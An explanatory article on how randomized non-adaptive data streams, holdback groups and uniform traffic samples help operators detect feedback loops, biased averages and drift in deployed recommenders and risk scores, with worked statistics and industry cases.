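# Randomized data streams and holdouts as a safeguard in deployed AI systems

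## What a randomized non-adaptive data stream is

A randomized non-adaptive data stream is a small, continuing supply of data about a deployed AI system, drawn from cases that the operator picks at random. The operator sets the selection probabilities in advance and does not change them in response to the system's predictions or earlier data. Most other data about a deployed system are not collected this way, because the system's own choices determine which cases its developers see. Yahoo ran such a stream on its front page in 2009, Twitter began one in 2016, and statisticians have proposed one for medical risk scores. In *Challenges to the monitoring of deployed AI systems*, a report for the US standards agency NIST, Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) quote repeated calls from practitioners for guidance on monitoring methods.

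A news site has 20 articles to choose from and room to feature one. A model estimates each article's click rate, the site features the article with the highest estimate, and the model keeps retraining on the new clicks. Yahoo's front page worked much like this. *Unbiased Offline Evaluation of Contextual-bandit-based News Article Recommendation Algorithms* (Li, Chu and colleagues, 2010) describes a pool of about 20 articles, click-rate estimates refreshed every five minutes, and one featured article at the top of the page. Each visit shows only whether the visitor clicked the featured article. The log never records what that visitor would have done with the other 19, however many visits it covers.

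Suppose that article A has a true click rate of 5% and article B one of 6%, but B gets only 2 clicks from its first 100 visitors. A result that low has about a one in 18 chance of happening. The model then estimates B's rate at 2%, so the site features A and never shows B again. A million visits later, the developers know A's rate to within a few hundredths of a percentage point, but their estimate for B is still 2%. Retraining doesn't help because all the new data are about A. Nothing in the log looks wrong either, because A performs just as the model predicted.

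If the site instead chooses the article at random on 1% of those visits, each article gets about 500 of the 10,000 random visits, and B should collect about 30 clicks. The new estimate, 6% give or take two points, is too rough to rank B above A but precise enough to show that the 2% estimate was wrong.

### Policy, adaptive data, feedback loop and drift

A *policy* is the rule a deployed system uses to choose an action for each request. It is usually a model, often with business rules added. Saito, Matsutani and colleagues (2020), in *Open Bandit Dataset and Pipeline*, write it as a function π that takes a context x (who is asking, what they clicked before) and returns a probability π(a|x) for each possible action a. The news site's policy gives the leading article probability 1 and the rest 0. A policy that chooses uniformly among the 20 articles gives each one probability 1/20.

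Data are *adaptive* when their selection depends on the system's outputs or on earlier results. Wang, Chen and Lu (2026), in *Sharp Characterization of Bias in Post-Bandit Inference*, give the example of a content platform whose algorithm allots exposure to each provider based on how users responded before, which in turn affects the provider's engagement figures. Statisticians who study such algorithms mostly use "adaptive" to mean this dependence on past observations. The wider definition, which includes dependence on the system's outputs, matters in deployment because even a model that is no longer updated affects which data are collected. If a lender rejects an applicant because of such a model's output, it never finds out whether that applicant would have repaid.

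When developers use adaptive data to train the next model or judge the current one, they create a *feedback loop*, in which the system's outputs shape the data later used to train or judge it. *Bias and Debias in Recommender System* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2020) divides the loop in recommenders into three stages: collection (users produce data), learning (the data are used to train a model) and serving (its recommendations affect what users do next). *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*, an earlier paper by Sculley, Holt and colleagues at Google, treats feedback loops as a maintenance problem. It separates direct loops, where a model influences the selection of its own future training data, from hidden ones, where two systems affect each other through the world. For example, a hidden loop can arise when one system picks the products on a page and another picks the reviews.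 For direct loops, the paper suggests using some randomization or keeping part of the data free of the model's influence, which is the idea behind a random stream.

The European Union has since regulated feedback loops through its AI Act. According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, developers of high-risk systems that keep learning after release must remove or minimize the risk that biased outputs enter the data the system later uses. The article requires appropriate mitigation but doesn't specify a method.

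*Drift* is a change over time that makes earlier measurements or training wrong. It can start in the world, as when a disease becomes more common or a risk factor becomes less predictive. Chislett, Aslett and colleagues (2024) list both causes in *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management*. Drift can also start with the users. *Odds-Ratio Thompson Sampling* (Kim, 2026) gives the hypothetical example of a shop whose weekend visitors browse more and buy less, so the purchase rates of two page designs fall from 10% and 12% to 5% and about 6.1%. Or it can start in the system itself. Sculley and colleagues describe a model that has adapted to a badly calibrated input and gets worse when another team quietly corrects that input.

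A developer who only wants to know which option is better can ignore much of the drift, but one who wants to know how well the product is doing can't. In Kim's shop, the second design stays ahead all weekend. The same pattern appeared in real data. Across 86 comparisons from 71 online experiments, the level common to both options varied about 25 times more than the difference between them.

A system can also cause the drift that makes its predictions less accurate. QRISK3 predicts a patient's ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease, and doctors may prescribe statins to patients with high scores. If the statins work, those patients have fewer heart attacks, and a model retrained on their records will underestimate the risk of similar patients who have not taken the drug. Chislett and colleagues call this feedback loop a performative effect.

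### Three forms of random stream

In a *random-action stream*, the operator draws the action at random for a small share of requests. Engineers at Kuaishou, a Chinese video app, did this for about two weeks in the spring of 2022. Whenever the recommender produced a list of videos for a user in the test, the software decided with a fixed probability whether to replace one of them with a video drawn uniformly from a set of 7,583 (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2022, *KuaiRand*). The published data contain 1,186,059 of these random showings. Developers learn from such a stream what would have happened if the policy had chosen differently. If they record the probability of each action (its propensity), they can also reweight the log to evaluate policies they have never run. The users who get the random item get a poorer recommendation, and the operator loses clicks. Those lost clicks are part of what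 theorists call regret, the reward lost by not always taking the best action.

It helps to check exactly what was randomized. Gao and colleagues' data contains randomly chosen videos, but they kept only users who had seen at least ten of them, which left 27,285 out of more than 200,000. Those users are not a random sample, and they probably watch more than most.

A *holdback group* consists of randomly chosen people who do not receive a change, or a model's guidance, for a long period. When Twitter introduced its personalized timeline in 2016, it kept a random 1% of users worldwide on the old reverse-chronological one. That group included nearly two million daily active accounts by the time *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (Huszár, Belli and colleagues, 2021) was written. Twitter could use the group to measure the effect of personalization as a whole, which it could not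 do by comparing two versions of the ranking model.

Medical statisticians also want a holdback group as a source of clean training data. *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating* (Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues, 2022) uses the example of a score for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that aspirin makes less likely. Under the proposal, doctors would treat a randomly chosen set of women according to best practice without the score, and developers would fit the next version to those women's records alone. This can seriously harm women in the group, because doctors allocate aspirin less accurately without the score. Holdouts also make more work for developers. Datadog, which sells monitoring software, notes that a holdout often lasts a quarter or more and that engineers must keep the switches for finished experiments in place until it ends.

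A *uniform traffic sample* is a set of real requests that the operator draws with equal probability for evaluation, whether or not a complaint or filter flagged them. Reviewers then grade what the system did. Sampling doesn't change the product for any user, but someone must pay for the grading, and a stranger may read users' requests. Developers can use the sample to estimate how often the system goes wrong in ordinary use, but not what another action would have achieved, because the sample includes only actions the policy chose. It also contains nothing from users who gave up and left.

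### Near relatives and hard cases

Machine learning developers routinely set aside a random part of their data as a *test set*, which they do not train on. Although the split is random, the data usually are not. If the news site sets aside a tenth of its log, that tenth contains A's clicks and none of B's, so a model that is wrong about B will pass the test. Gao and colleagues note that, for recommenders in general, scores on an ordinary test set do not measure performance on pairs of users and items that never occurred in it. A test set also does not change after the split, so developers cannot use it to detect later drift.

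An A/B test comes much closer. The operator randomly assigns users to either the current product or a changed version, and if the split is fixed, the assignment is non-adaptive. But the test ends, and if the change ships, the control users get it too. Spotify's *What is a Holdout Group?* recommends keeping 1–5% of users off all new features in some area of the product, because changes that each did well in their own test can do harm together. The company reports that its holdout groups have revealed such cases. A holdout group is in effect an A/B test that covers many changes and continues after the first result comes in.

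In a *gradual rollout*, the operator releases a change in stages, for example to 5% of users, then 20%, then everyone. The early stages are not always random, and many companies start with their own staff or a single country. More importantly, the pace often depends on how the previous stage went, which makes the allocation adaptive. Once the rollout is complete, no users without the change remain for comparison.

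*Thompson sampling*, a popular method for choosing among options while learning about them, does not produce a random stream in the sense defined above, even though it chooses an option for each visitor at random. It gives each option a share of traffic equal to its current probability of being the best. If the evidence so far gives three options a 62%, 8% and 30% chance of being best, those are their shares of the next batch of visitors. Because these probabilities come from earlier results, an option that had an unlucky start gets less of the data that could correct the low estimate. Yan and Zhong (2026), in *Optimism Stabilizes Thompson Sampling for Adaptive Inference*, therefore treat the method's output as adaptive data, for which standard confidence intervals can fail.

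For a week in November 2019, the Japanese fashion retailer ZOZOTOWN selected items by both Thompson sampling and uniform random choice, picking one of the two methods at random for each impression. Only the log from uniform choice qualifies as a random stream. Companies have a clear reason to prefer Thompson sampling, though. In the campaign that covered all items, Saito and colleagues report a click rate of 0.50% under Thompson sampling and 0.35% under uniform choice.

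*Epsilon-greedy exploration* is a simpler method. With a small probability ε, the system picks uniformly among all options, and otherwise it picks the one with the best estimate. The uniform picks form a random stream if ε stays fixed and the log marks which picks were uniform. The mark is easy to forget, but without it the uniform picks of the leading option can't be separated from the rest. With 20 articles and ε at 10%, the leading article appears on 90.5% of visits, and only one in 181 of those appearances comes from a uniform pick.

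A *fixed probe* is an unchanging test input that a developer sends to a system repeatedly to see whether its behaviour has changed. Probes are non-adaptive because nothing the system does alters them. They complement a random stream but are not one themselves, because they don't sample use. If the answers to 200 probes change overnight, the developer knows that something in the system has changed, but not how many users the change affects.

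Users who switch personalization off are a poor substitute for a randomized holdback group because they select themselves. Twitter let its personalized users opt out, and although the model didn't choose who did, people who look for that setting probably differ from those who never open the menu. Chislett and colleagues raise the same objection to filling a medical holdout with volunteers, because a model trained on them would fit the kind of patient who volunteers. Choosing whole hospitals at random would avoid this self-selection, but with few hospitals to draw from, there is a real risk that the holdout would be unrepresentative.

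### The argument in five premises

The case for keeping a random stream rests on five premises, and it fails for any system of which one of them is false.

1. *Some errors do not show in adaptive data.* The news site's mistake about B is one. How common and how costly such errors are in real products is a matter of evidence.
2. *Random data make those errors visible.* The form has to suit the error. A uniform traffic sample would never have uncovered the mistake about B, because the policy had stopped showing it.
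3. *A small stream makes them visible soon enough to act.* Five hundred visits sufficed for an error of four percentage points and would not have sufficed for an error of one. Rare failures need far more data.
4. *The stream stays independent of the system and measures the right thing.* Twitter's held-back users still read posts shared by people with personalized timelines, so personalization reached them indirectly. And a stream that records clicks may miss what the developers care about.
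5. *The stream costs less than the harm it prevents.* Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues argue that it generally does for risk scores, because a holdout confines the cost of poor predictions to the people in it, whereas the alternatives spread inaccuracy over the whole population. Chislett and colleagues, who also favour holdouts, answer that where going without the score could do patients direct harm, even consenting volunteers may not make one justifiable.

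## Why data chosen by the system can mislead its developers

A system that chooses its own data can mislead its developers in three ways. It can leave out the outcomes they need. It can bias their averages, even when every observation is correct. And when people act successfully on its predictions, the results can make those predictions look wrong.

### Missing outcomes

*Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) proves how far retraining can go wrong, using the case of a lender with two types of applicant, all of whom would repay. Nine in ten applicants are of type −1 and one in ten are of type +1. The lender's model has a single parameter θ, which must lie between 0 and some maximum B. Each applicant's score is θ times their type. The model converts this score into a probability of repayment, and the lender approves everyone who scores at least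 0.

If the lender could see every outcome, the best value would be θ = 0, which gives all applicants the same score and approves them all. But if the lender starts with any θ above 0, type −1 applicants score below 0 and are all rejected. Its records then contain only type +1 applicants, who all repaid, and the model fits those records better as θ increases. Retraining therefore pushes θ up to B. With B = 3, the model gives type −1 applicants a 5% chance of repaying, although all of them would repay. The model looks excellent on the lender's records because it gives a 95% chance to the applicants in them, who all repaid. Since B can be any number, the retrained model can end up arbitrarily far from the right one, even if no applicant reacts to it.

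The example is extreme because the model has to treat the two types as opposites. A more flexible model wouldn't have to draw conclusions about one type from the other, but it would still have no data on type −1. Real lenders also lack data on whether the applicants they reject would have repaid their loans. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, a 2025 paper on such decisions, cites studies in which tests on approved applicants gave systematically wrong estimates of how accurate and fair credit algorithms were for all applicants. Similarly, a judge who detains a defendant before trial never learns what that person would have done if released.

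Bad luck alone can have the same effect, as it did with the news site's article B. Suppose two options succeed 60% and 50% of the time, and a "greedy" system tries each once, then always picks the one with the higher average. In 20% of cases (0.4 × 0.5), the better option fails its only trial and the worse one succeeds. The better option's average is then zero and the worse one's stays above zero, so the system never tries the better option again. More initial trials make this less likely but don't rule it out. *Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes* (2026) describes proofs that such failures have a substantial probability even after many initial samples, and that some chance of permanent failure is typical when a system chooses among several options.

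### Biased averages

Suppose you toss a fair coin, and toss it again only if the first toss is a head. Half the time you get a single tail, so the share of heads is 0. A quarter of the time you get two heads, for a share of 1, and a quarter of the time you get a head and then a tail, for a share of 0.5. The expected share is 0.25 + 0.125 = 0.375, although the coin is fair and you recorded every toss. It is below 0.5 because a first head leads to a second toss, which tends to pull the share back towards 0.5, while a first tail leaves the share at 0.

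Nie, Tian and colleagues (2017) proved in *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias* that the same asymmetry appears much more generally. Their theorem has two conditions. A higher average must never make an option less likely to get the next observation, and when the system passes over an option, that option's exact results must not affect which of the others it picks. When both hold, an option's average is never too high in expectation, and it is too low whenever the option's own results affect how often the system picks it. Greedy selection, epsilon-greedy and Thompson sampling all meet the conditions.

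Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2019), in *Are sample means in multi-armed bandits positively or negatively biased?*, give a formula for the size of the error:

bias = −Cov(average, number of observations) / E[number of observations]

For the coin, the covariance is 0.1875 and the expected number of tosses is 1.5, so the bias is −0.125. In a random stream, the number of observations doesn't depend on the results, so the covariance and the bias are both zero.

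The error also depends on how developers combine the numbers. If 1,000 people play the coin game, they can expect 750 heads in 1,500 tosses, which is exactly half. The error appears only when someone averages the players' individual averages. A developer who compares the click rates of 1,000 articles, many of them with few visits, can run into the same error because each click rate is a separate average.

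Developers also cannot correct the bias by adjusting every average upwards. Shin and colleagues show that the bias changes direction when someone stops an experiment because the results look good, or picks the option that did best. If you toss a fair coin until the first head, the expected proportion of heads is about 0.69, above the true probability of 0.5. A team that ends a test early and reports the winner's click rate may therefore overestimate that rate, even though the algorithm's sampling pulls the averages down.

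Wang and colleagues worked out the size of the downward bias for UCB1, a standard bandit algorithm, and its relatives. UCB1 adds a bonus to each option's average and picks the option with the highest total. The bonus shrinks as an option gets more observations, so the algorithm keeps returning to options with few observations. For an option that is worse than the best, the bias is on the order of the standard error squared, so a standard error of 0.01 goes with a bias of roughly 0.0001. The bias is smaller still for the best option when there is only one.

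The bias is much larger when several options tie for best, and is then comparable to the standard error, apart from logarithmic factors. Wang and colleagues give an example with three tied options and 1,000 rounds, in which a developer tests whether one option is worse than a benchmark it actually meets. A one-sided test that should give a false alarm 5% of the time gives one 6.8% of the time, and still about 6.6% of the time with 10,000 rounds. In two-sided tests the main errors cancel.

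If a system keeps exploring, biased averages are usually a smaller problem than having so few observations of the worse options. These results do not extend to Thompson sampling or to systems that tailor their choices to each user, and they hold only if the system explores a minimum amount. Without any exploration, UCB1 becomes the greedy system described above and can permanently abandon the best option.

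### Success that erases its own evidence

Retraining can make a score like QRISK3 underestimate risk, because treatment lowers the heart attack rate in the new training data. If doctors then act on the new score, it can alternate between too low and correct. Suppose a group of patients has a 20% risk of a heart attack, doctors treat everyone who scores 15% or more, and treatment halves the risk. The retrained score is 10%, so doctors stop treating similar patients. Their heart attack rate goes back up to 20%, the next retraining restores the old score, and treatment resumes. Every second group of patients goes untreated, even though each version of the score describes its training data accurately.

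Liley, Emerson and colleagues (2021), in *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias*, show that with repeated updating of this kind, the scores can either swing between two values for ever or converge to a point where they predict their own effect. In a simple version of the argument, let h(s) be the rate of heart attacks after doctors have acted on a score s. Retraining on the latest records makes h(s) the next score. If a higher score brings more treatment, h(s) falls as s rises, so a higher score now means a lower one next time and a higher one the time after. The odd-numbered and even-numbered scores therefore form two series, each of which keeps moving in one direction until it settles. The two series may settle on the same value or on different ones.

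The scores converge if doctors respond more gradually. Suppose treatment cuts the risk by a quarter at a score of 10%, by half at 20%, and proportionally in between.

| Retraining | Score if doctors treat at 15% or more | Score if treatment rises with the score |
|---|---|---|
| Before the first | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 20% | 15% |
| 3 | 10% | 12.5% |
| 4 | 20% | 13.75% |
| Long run | alternates | 13.3% |

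A score of 13.3% is correct for patients who get the treatment that such a score leads to. But their untreated risk is still 20%, and treatment now reduces it by a third instead of a half. Liley and colleagues argue that neither result is desirable. They also show that actual performance can get worse even as the developers' methods for fitting the model improve.

The loop can also push scores upwards. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) describes a model that wrongly flags a patient. Retraining on the resulting outcome then reinforces the mistake, and the model overestimates the risk of similar patients.

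One remedy is a holdback group, which would need about 10,000 people for the pre-eclampsia score, according to Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues. Another is to keep the old records and include them in retraining. A study cited in *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025), a review of how medical models degrade, found that models retrained on the full history coped better with feedback loops than models updated on recent data alone. That makes sense where the older records include patients whom no score had yet affected, but drift makes the oldest records the least reliable.

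### Loops that correct themselves

Sceptics can reply that many feedback loops are weak. In support, they can cite a theorem by Perdomo and colleagues, restated by Valdrighi and colleagues, that repeated retraining converges if εβ/γ is less than 1. Here ε measures how far the data shift when the model changes, β how strongly the training gradient responds to shifts in the data, and γ how sharply the training loss curves around its minimum. In the gradual-treatment example, with squared error as the loss, β/γ is 1 and ε is 0.5, so each retraining halves the distance to 13.3%. The strict 15% threshold violates the condition, because a tiny change in a score near the threshold changes the patient's risk by ten percentage points.

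The theorem guarantees only that retraining converges, and 13.3% is a poor value to converge to. It also assumes that developers see every outcome, but the lender does not.

Data on one option sometimes contain information about another. *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits* (2025) identifies problems that a greedy system does solve, such as a choice between two options whose success rates add up to a known number, so every observation of one is also evidence about the other. Similarly, a news site whose model predicts clicks from topic and length might learn about an article it never features from similar articles that it does feature.

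A loop can even work against an earlier bias. *Bias In, Bias Out?* (2019) considers a hiring manager who demands more of African American applicants than of white ones. The African American applicants who are hired are therefore stronger in ways that the data don't capture. An algorithm trained on the people hired then overrates African American applicants, and the more biased the manager was, the more it favours them. The loop doesn't fully correct the bias, because the algorithm's estimates are still wrong.

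Developers can also limit the damage without randomizing. Valdrighi and colleagues propose that a lender set upper and lower limits on how likely rejected applicants are to repay, then train its model for the worst case within those limits. In lending experiments, their method performed almost as well as retraining with every outcome visible. But its guarantee weakens as the lender rejects more people or knows less about them, and a lender that knows nothing about them has to use limits of 0% and 100%.

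A feedback loop is harmful when the system never chooses some options, data on the other options reveal little about them, and developers judge each new model on records that the old one selected. For risk scores, the loop gets stronger when the treatment works better and when doctors follow the score more closely.

### Simulated and live evidence

It is much less clear how often real products meet those conditions. In *Bias Mitigation for AI-Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, Stoecker, Bayer and Weber (2025) screened 347 papers for studies that tested a remedy for such loops while the model kept updating. They found 24, of which 22 concerned recommenders. Fourteen of the 24 used only simulations, seven used only live A/B tests and three used both. The 347 papers included many on other subjects, so 24 out of 347 is not the share of remedies tested this way. A 2024 survey of popularity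 bias, which the review cites, is a better guide. In that survey, 115 of 127 studies tested offline without updating the model.

Such tests can miss the later failure of a remedy that works at first. The review reports failures of this kind in simulations of many retraining rounds. Of the seven studies that relied only on live tests, six measured only performance, such as click rates, and not fairness. Stoecker and colleagues also note that a feedback loop can do good when it brings a high-quality item to more people. However, it is hard to tell whether an item is popular because of its quality or because the system kept showing it.

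In a simulation, the researchers decide how strong the loop is. The simulated users in *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026) pick from the recommender's list of 20 items with a fixed probability and otherwise choose for themselves. By varying that probability, researchers can learn what a loop of a given strength would do, but they need data from real products to find out how strong real loops are.

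Some of those data come from MovieLens, a film-rating site that asks new users to rate 15 films before it personalizes their recommendations. Pan, Cui and colleagues (2021) found in *Correcting the User Feedback-Loop Bias for Recommendation Systems* that the average rating jumps at the 16th film and then gradually declines. Ratings from before and after personalization therefore aren't interchangeable. But any working recommender would cause such a jump, so the logs don't show that retraining makes the model worse.

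Evidence from live systems that retraining causes harm is scarcer, though it includes a failed retraining at Pinterest. The best evidence that a live system can miss what it doesn't show comes from a randomized experiment on a large short-video platform. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, studied a campaign in which celebrities urged viewers to go to sleep. The platform ranked these videos higher between 1 and 5 a.m. for a randomly chosen group of users. During the campaign week, that group's late-night use rose 14.75% and its overall use rose 2.18%. Use stayed higher for weeks after the campaign ended.

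Luo and colleagues explain this as a missing-outcome error that the campaign happened to correct. The recommender had rarely shown some users celebrity content, so it had too little evidence to change its estimate of their interest. The campaign supplied that evidence, and the recommender then showed them more celebrity content. The randomization establishes that the campaign increased use, but the explanation is less certain because it rests on patterns in the logs, such as what users saw afterwards and how the effect varied with their earlier exposure. The campaign was also meant to encourage people to go to bed, so the correction was an improvement only by the platform's measure of engagement.

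## Serving random actions to a small share of requests

The go-to-sleep campaign seems to have corrected the recommender's estimates by accident. A random-action stream lets an operator deliberately collect the missing evidence for every action in the pool.

### From random draw to estimate

On the news site with 20 articles, the procedure has five steps.

1. The developers choose a share of requests, say 1%, and a list of actions to draw from, here the 20 articles.
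2. When a request arrives, the software decides at random whether it belongs to the 1%. If it does, the software ignores the policy and picks one of the 20 articles, each with probability 1/20.
3. The software logs what it knew about the visitor, the article, the propensity (1/20) and whether the visitor clicked. It has to log the propensity at that moment. If an editor adds a 21st article an hour later, the propensity becomes 1/21, and it may be impossible to reconstruct the old value afterwards.
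4. The software marks these requests, so that developers can separate them from the rest of the log.
5. The developers train new models on some of the random requests and evaluate them on others. A model evaluated on its own training data could score well by memorizing it.

Suppose the developers have a new policy π and want to know its click rate before they deploy it. The plain average of the random log won't do, because that is the click rate of random choice. Instead they weight each outcome by how much more or less often the new policy would have chosen the logged action:

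estimate = (1/n) × Σ rᵢ × π(aᵢ|xᵢ) / pᵢ

Here n is the number of random requests, rᵢ is the reward on request i (1 for a click, 0 otherwise), π(aᵢ|xᵢ) is the probability that the new policy would have chosen the logged action, and pᵢ is the propensity. Statisticians call this method *inverse-propensity weighting*.

To see why the estimate is unbiased, take a visitor with context x, and let r(x,a) be the chance that this visitor clicks on article a. The random draw picks a with probability p(a|x), and the average contribution to the estimate is then r(x,a) × π(a|x) / p(a|x). Summing over all the articles gives

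Σₐ p(a|x) × r(x,a) × π(a|x) / p(a|x) = Σₐ π(a|x) × r(x,a)

The propensities cancel, leaving the click rate the new policy would achieve with this visitor. The same holds for every visitor, so it holds for the average. The propensities don't have to be equal, but p(a|x) must be above zero for every action the new policy might choose. If an action has a propensity of zero, its term is missing from the left-hand sum, and the estimate is the same as if nobody would ever click that action.

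With 10 million requests a day, a 1% stream contains 100,000. If the new policy always picks a single article for each visitor, the random draw matches its choice one time in 20, or about 5,000 times. Those requests get a weight of 20, and the other 95,000 get a weight of 0. If the policy's true click rate is 5%, about 250 of the 5,000 visitors click, and the estimate is 250 × 20 / 100,000 = 5%. The standard error is about √(0.05 × 0.95 / 5,000), or 0.3 percentage points. One day of data is therefore enough to distinguish a click rate of 5% from 4%, but not from 5.2%.

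The developers can score any number of policies on the same 100,000 requests, whereas an A/B test needs new visitors for each policy. If they score hundreds and keep the best, their estimate of how well it performs will probably be too high, for the reason Shin and colleagues give. In this example, if random articles get a 4% click rate where the current policy gets 5%, the site loses only 1,000 of its 500,000 daily clicks.

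### The failed retraining at Pinterest

Pinterest's users save images, called pins, to themed boards. When someone opens a pin, a feature called Related Pins recommends others like it. *Related Pins at Pinterest* (Liu, Rogers and colleagues, 2017) describes a system that narrows billions of pins to roughly 1,000 candidates, which a ranking model then puts in order. The first ranking model learned from logs that no ranking model had yet influenced. It made users more than 30% more likely to save and click on the results.

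Over the following months, the logs filled with pins that this model had ranked highly. When the team trained a new model with the same features on the latest data, it performed no better than the one already in use. Liu and colleagues suspected that the feedback loop was the cause. The new model had learned almost entirely from pins its predecessor ranked highly, but in use it had to rank all the candidates, including bad ones that the predecessor had ranked too low to be shown.

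Pinterest then set aside a small percentage of traffic and, for those requests, showed a random sample from all its candidate sources in random order. Each user got these results on only a small random subset of queries, to limit the harm to anyone's experience. This traffic produced far less training data than the full log, but models trained on it did better than models trained on the ordinary data.

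The team had a similar problem whenever it added a new source of candidates. If the source did badly in a test, either its pins were poor or the ranking model had never been trained on pins of that kind. The engineers therefore collected training data on the new candidates for some time before training a new model and running the test.

This is the best-documented case of a random stream repairing a live system, but Liu and colleagues did not publish the share of traffic it received, the size of the improvement or the engagement they lost. They also didn't test their diagnosis separately. The success of the remedy supports the diagnosis, but the wider range of pins may have mattered more than the randomness. The random sample came from the candidates, so a pin that no candidate source returned still had a propensity of zero.

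### Recent streams at large recommenders

Later designs randomize only part of the page of results. YouTube shows two randomly chosen candidates in prominent positions on a small fraction of requests. *ACT* (Chang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) explains that shuffling the whole list can make the user's experience significantly worse. Kuaishou inserts one random video at a random position. It began with the two-week experiment of 2022, and *ConAlign* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the random stream is now a permanent part of the product. Neither company has published the share of requests affected.

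iFood, a Brazilian food delivery company, has. According to Granado, Oliveira and colleagues (2025), in *Personalized Recommendation of Dish and Restaurant Collections on iFood*, 0.5% of its recommendations of themed collections, such as "Free Delivery", are a random pair. When the team trained its model on purchases from those pairs, orders per recommendation card rose 18.32% over the previous version in an A/B test, and orders per app visit rose 0.26%. Random data can't take all the credit. The previous version had learned from a different part of the app, a carousel of food categories, so the new one was also the first to learn from the cards it was meant to choose.

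YouTube uses its random pairs to evaluate adjustments to its ranking formula. The formula has a main goal and several secondary goals that each have a minimum level. An unrelated change to a model can push a secondary measure below its minimum, so software searches for the smallest adjustment to the formula that brings the measure back to that level. To test each adjustment, the software checks which video in every random pair the adjusted formula would rank higher, then averages the measure over those videos. It repeats the search regularly, for example every day. In a live test of a model variant that lowered one measure by 13.4%, the adjustment reduced the loss to 2.25%.

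Chang and colleagues also compared such estimates with the results of 100 past A/B tests and found a correlation of 0.82, which means the estimates account for about two-thirds of the variation in live results. That is accurate enough to screen out bad ideas, but close decisions still require an A/B test. Granado and colleagues report a similar match at iFood but show it for only three experiments.

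Random data can also show how far averages from ordinary traffic are from what users would do with an arbitrary item. *When Category Means Move* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compared recommended and randomly chosen videos in Kuaishou's 2022 data, using the same 12,472 users and 5,486 videos for both. The share of a video that people watched, capped at 100%, averaged 34% when the recommender had chosen the video and 13% when it was chosen at random. Most of the gap arose within individual videos, with people watching more of the same video when the recommender had picked it for them.

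For someone who wants to know how the product performs, 34% is the right figure. But such averages can mislead a manager deciding which categories of video to buy or promote, because they partly reflect how well the recommender matched each category to its audience. In this case the ranking of categories was fairly similar in both logs, with seven of the ten best in the ordinary log also among the ten best in the random one. The averages themselves were less reliable, but a small amount of random data largely corrected them. Corrections for each category, calculated from nine days of random showings, left an average error of 2.5 percentage points in the following eight days.

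### Adding noise to predictions

In a large system where many models feed into one another, engineers may not know what the system should do without a particular model's prediction, or how that prediction could feed back into the model. *Feedback Detection for Live Predictors* (Wager, Chamandy and colleagues at Stanford and Google, 2014) proposes a milder kind of randomization for this situation, in which the software adds a small amount of random noise to the model's prediction before the rest of the system uses it.

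Their example is a search engine's classifier that predicts whether a result is news. From past data it has learned that news results get many clicks. The search engine now features results with high scores, which brings them more clicks, which raises their scores further. To detect such a loop, let ŷₜ be today's score for a result and ν the noise, so that the search engine acts on ŷₜ + ν. Suppose that each extra point in the score it acts on raises tomorrow's score ŷₜ₊₁ by β points. Developers can then estimate β with a simple regression:

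β ≈ Cov(ŷₜ₊₁, ν) / Var(ν)

Today's scores are correlated with tomorrow's for many reasons, such as the lasting popularity of a page. The noise added to today's scores is unrelated to those reasons. If it predicts tomorrow's scores, the system must have a feedback loop, and the developers can measure the loop's strength without knowing what path it takes.

The standard error of β is roughly the standard deviation of tomorrow's scores divided by the product of the noise's standard deviation and √n. If the scores have a standard deviation of 1, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1 and n is 100,000, the standard error is about 0.03. Developers can reduce this error by predicting tomorrow's scores from today's and subtracting the predictions first. If that removes 90% of the variance, the standard error falls to 0.01. When the loop only starts above some threshold, they can fit a curve instead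 of a single slope, but they then have to assume that feedback adds some amount to the score the model would otherwise have given.

Wager and colleagues tested this method on about 100,000 records from the logs of a classifier in use at a search engine. They created artificial feedback with half a dozen rules that made high scores raise the classifier's later inputs. They then simulated five periods with noise of 0.1 on the log-odds scale, enough to move a prediction of 50% to 47.5% or 52.5%. The method recovered the approximate shape of the feedback, even though the rules violated the method's assumption that feedback is additive. The pilot supports the statistical method, but it does not show the method detecting a feedback loop in a live product.

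Noise this small would not have helped the news site with article B. On the log-odds scale, the mistaken estimate of 2% is 0.95 below article A's 5%, nearly ten times the standard deviation of the noise, so B would almost never appear. The method can measure how strongly a system reacts to its own predictions, but it can't provide the outcomes of actions the policy has ruled out.

### Training on random and ordinary data together

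A random stream is often too small to train a large model on its own, so developers combine it with the ordinary log. *Bounding System-Induced Biases in Recommender Systems with A Randomized Dataset* (Liu, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) reviews the main ways to do this. Developers can use the random data to estimate weights for the ordinary records, or to train a model that fills in missing outcomes. AutoDebias does both. It uses the random data to adjust the weights and filled-in outcomes, trains the recommender on the ordinary log with those settings, and repeats. Another approach is to train a separate model on each dataset while keeping the models' parameters similar, as in CausE, or their predictions similar, as in Bridge.

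Kuaishou's ConAlign also uses two models. One learns from the ordinary log. The other learns from the random stream, takes the first model's internal representation of each user and video as an input, and produces the final ranking. Training pulls the second model's representation towards the first model's only on examples that the first predicts better. Every training batch contains a fixed number of examples from each source, so the ordinary log can't dominate training.

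Zhang and colleagues at Kuaishou tested ConAlign against other methods on the company's 2022 data. Each score below is roughly the chance that a model ranks a video the user engaged with above one they did not, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Training method | Ordinary test data | Random test data |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.611 | 0.562 |
| Weights from estimated propensities | 0.598 | 0.542 |
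| KD-Debias (ordinary data only) | 0.608 | 0.568 |
| KD-label (taught by a model trained on random data) | 0.605 | 0.601 |
| InterD (one teacher for each kind of data) | 0.619 | 0.625 |
| ConAlign | 0.615 | 0.637 |

The three methods that learn from random outcomes did clearly better on the random test data, while KD-Debias, which doesn't use them, barely improved on no correction. Weighting by estimated propensities worsened results, though it helped on a small dataset of coat ratings. The accuracy of estimated propensities depends on the model that produces them, so the procedure above logs the true ones.

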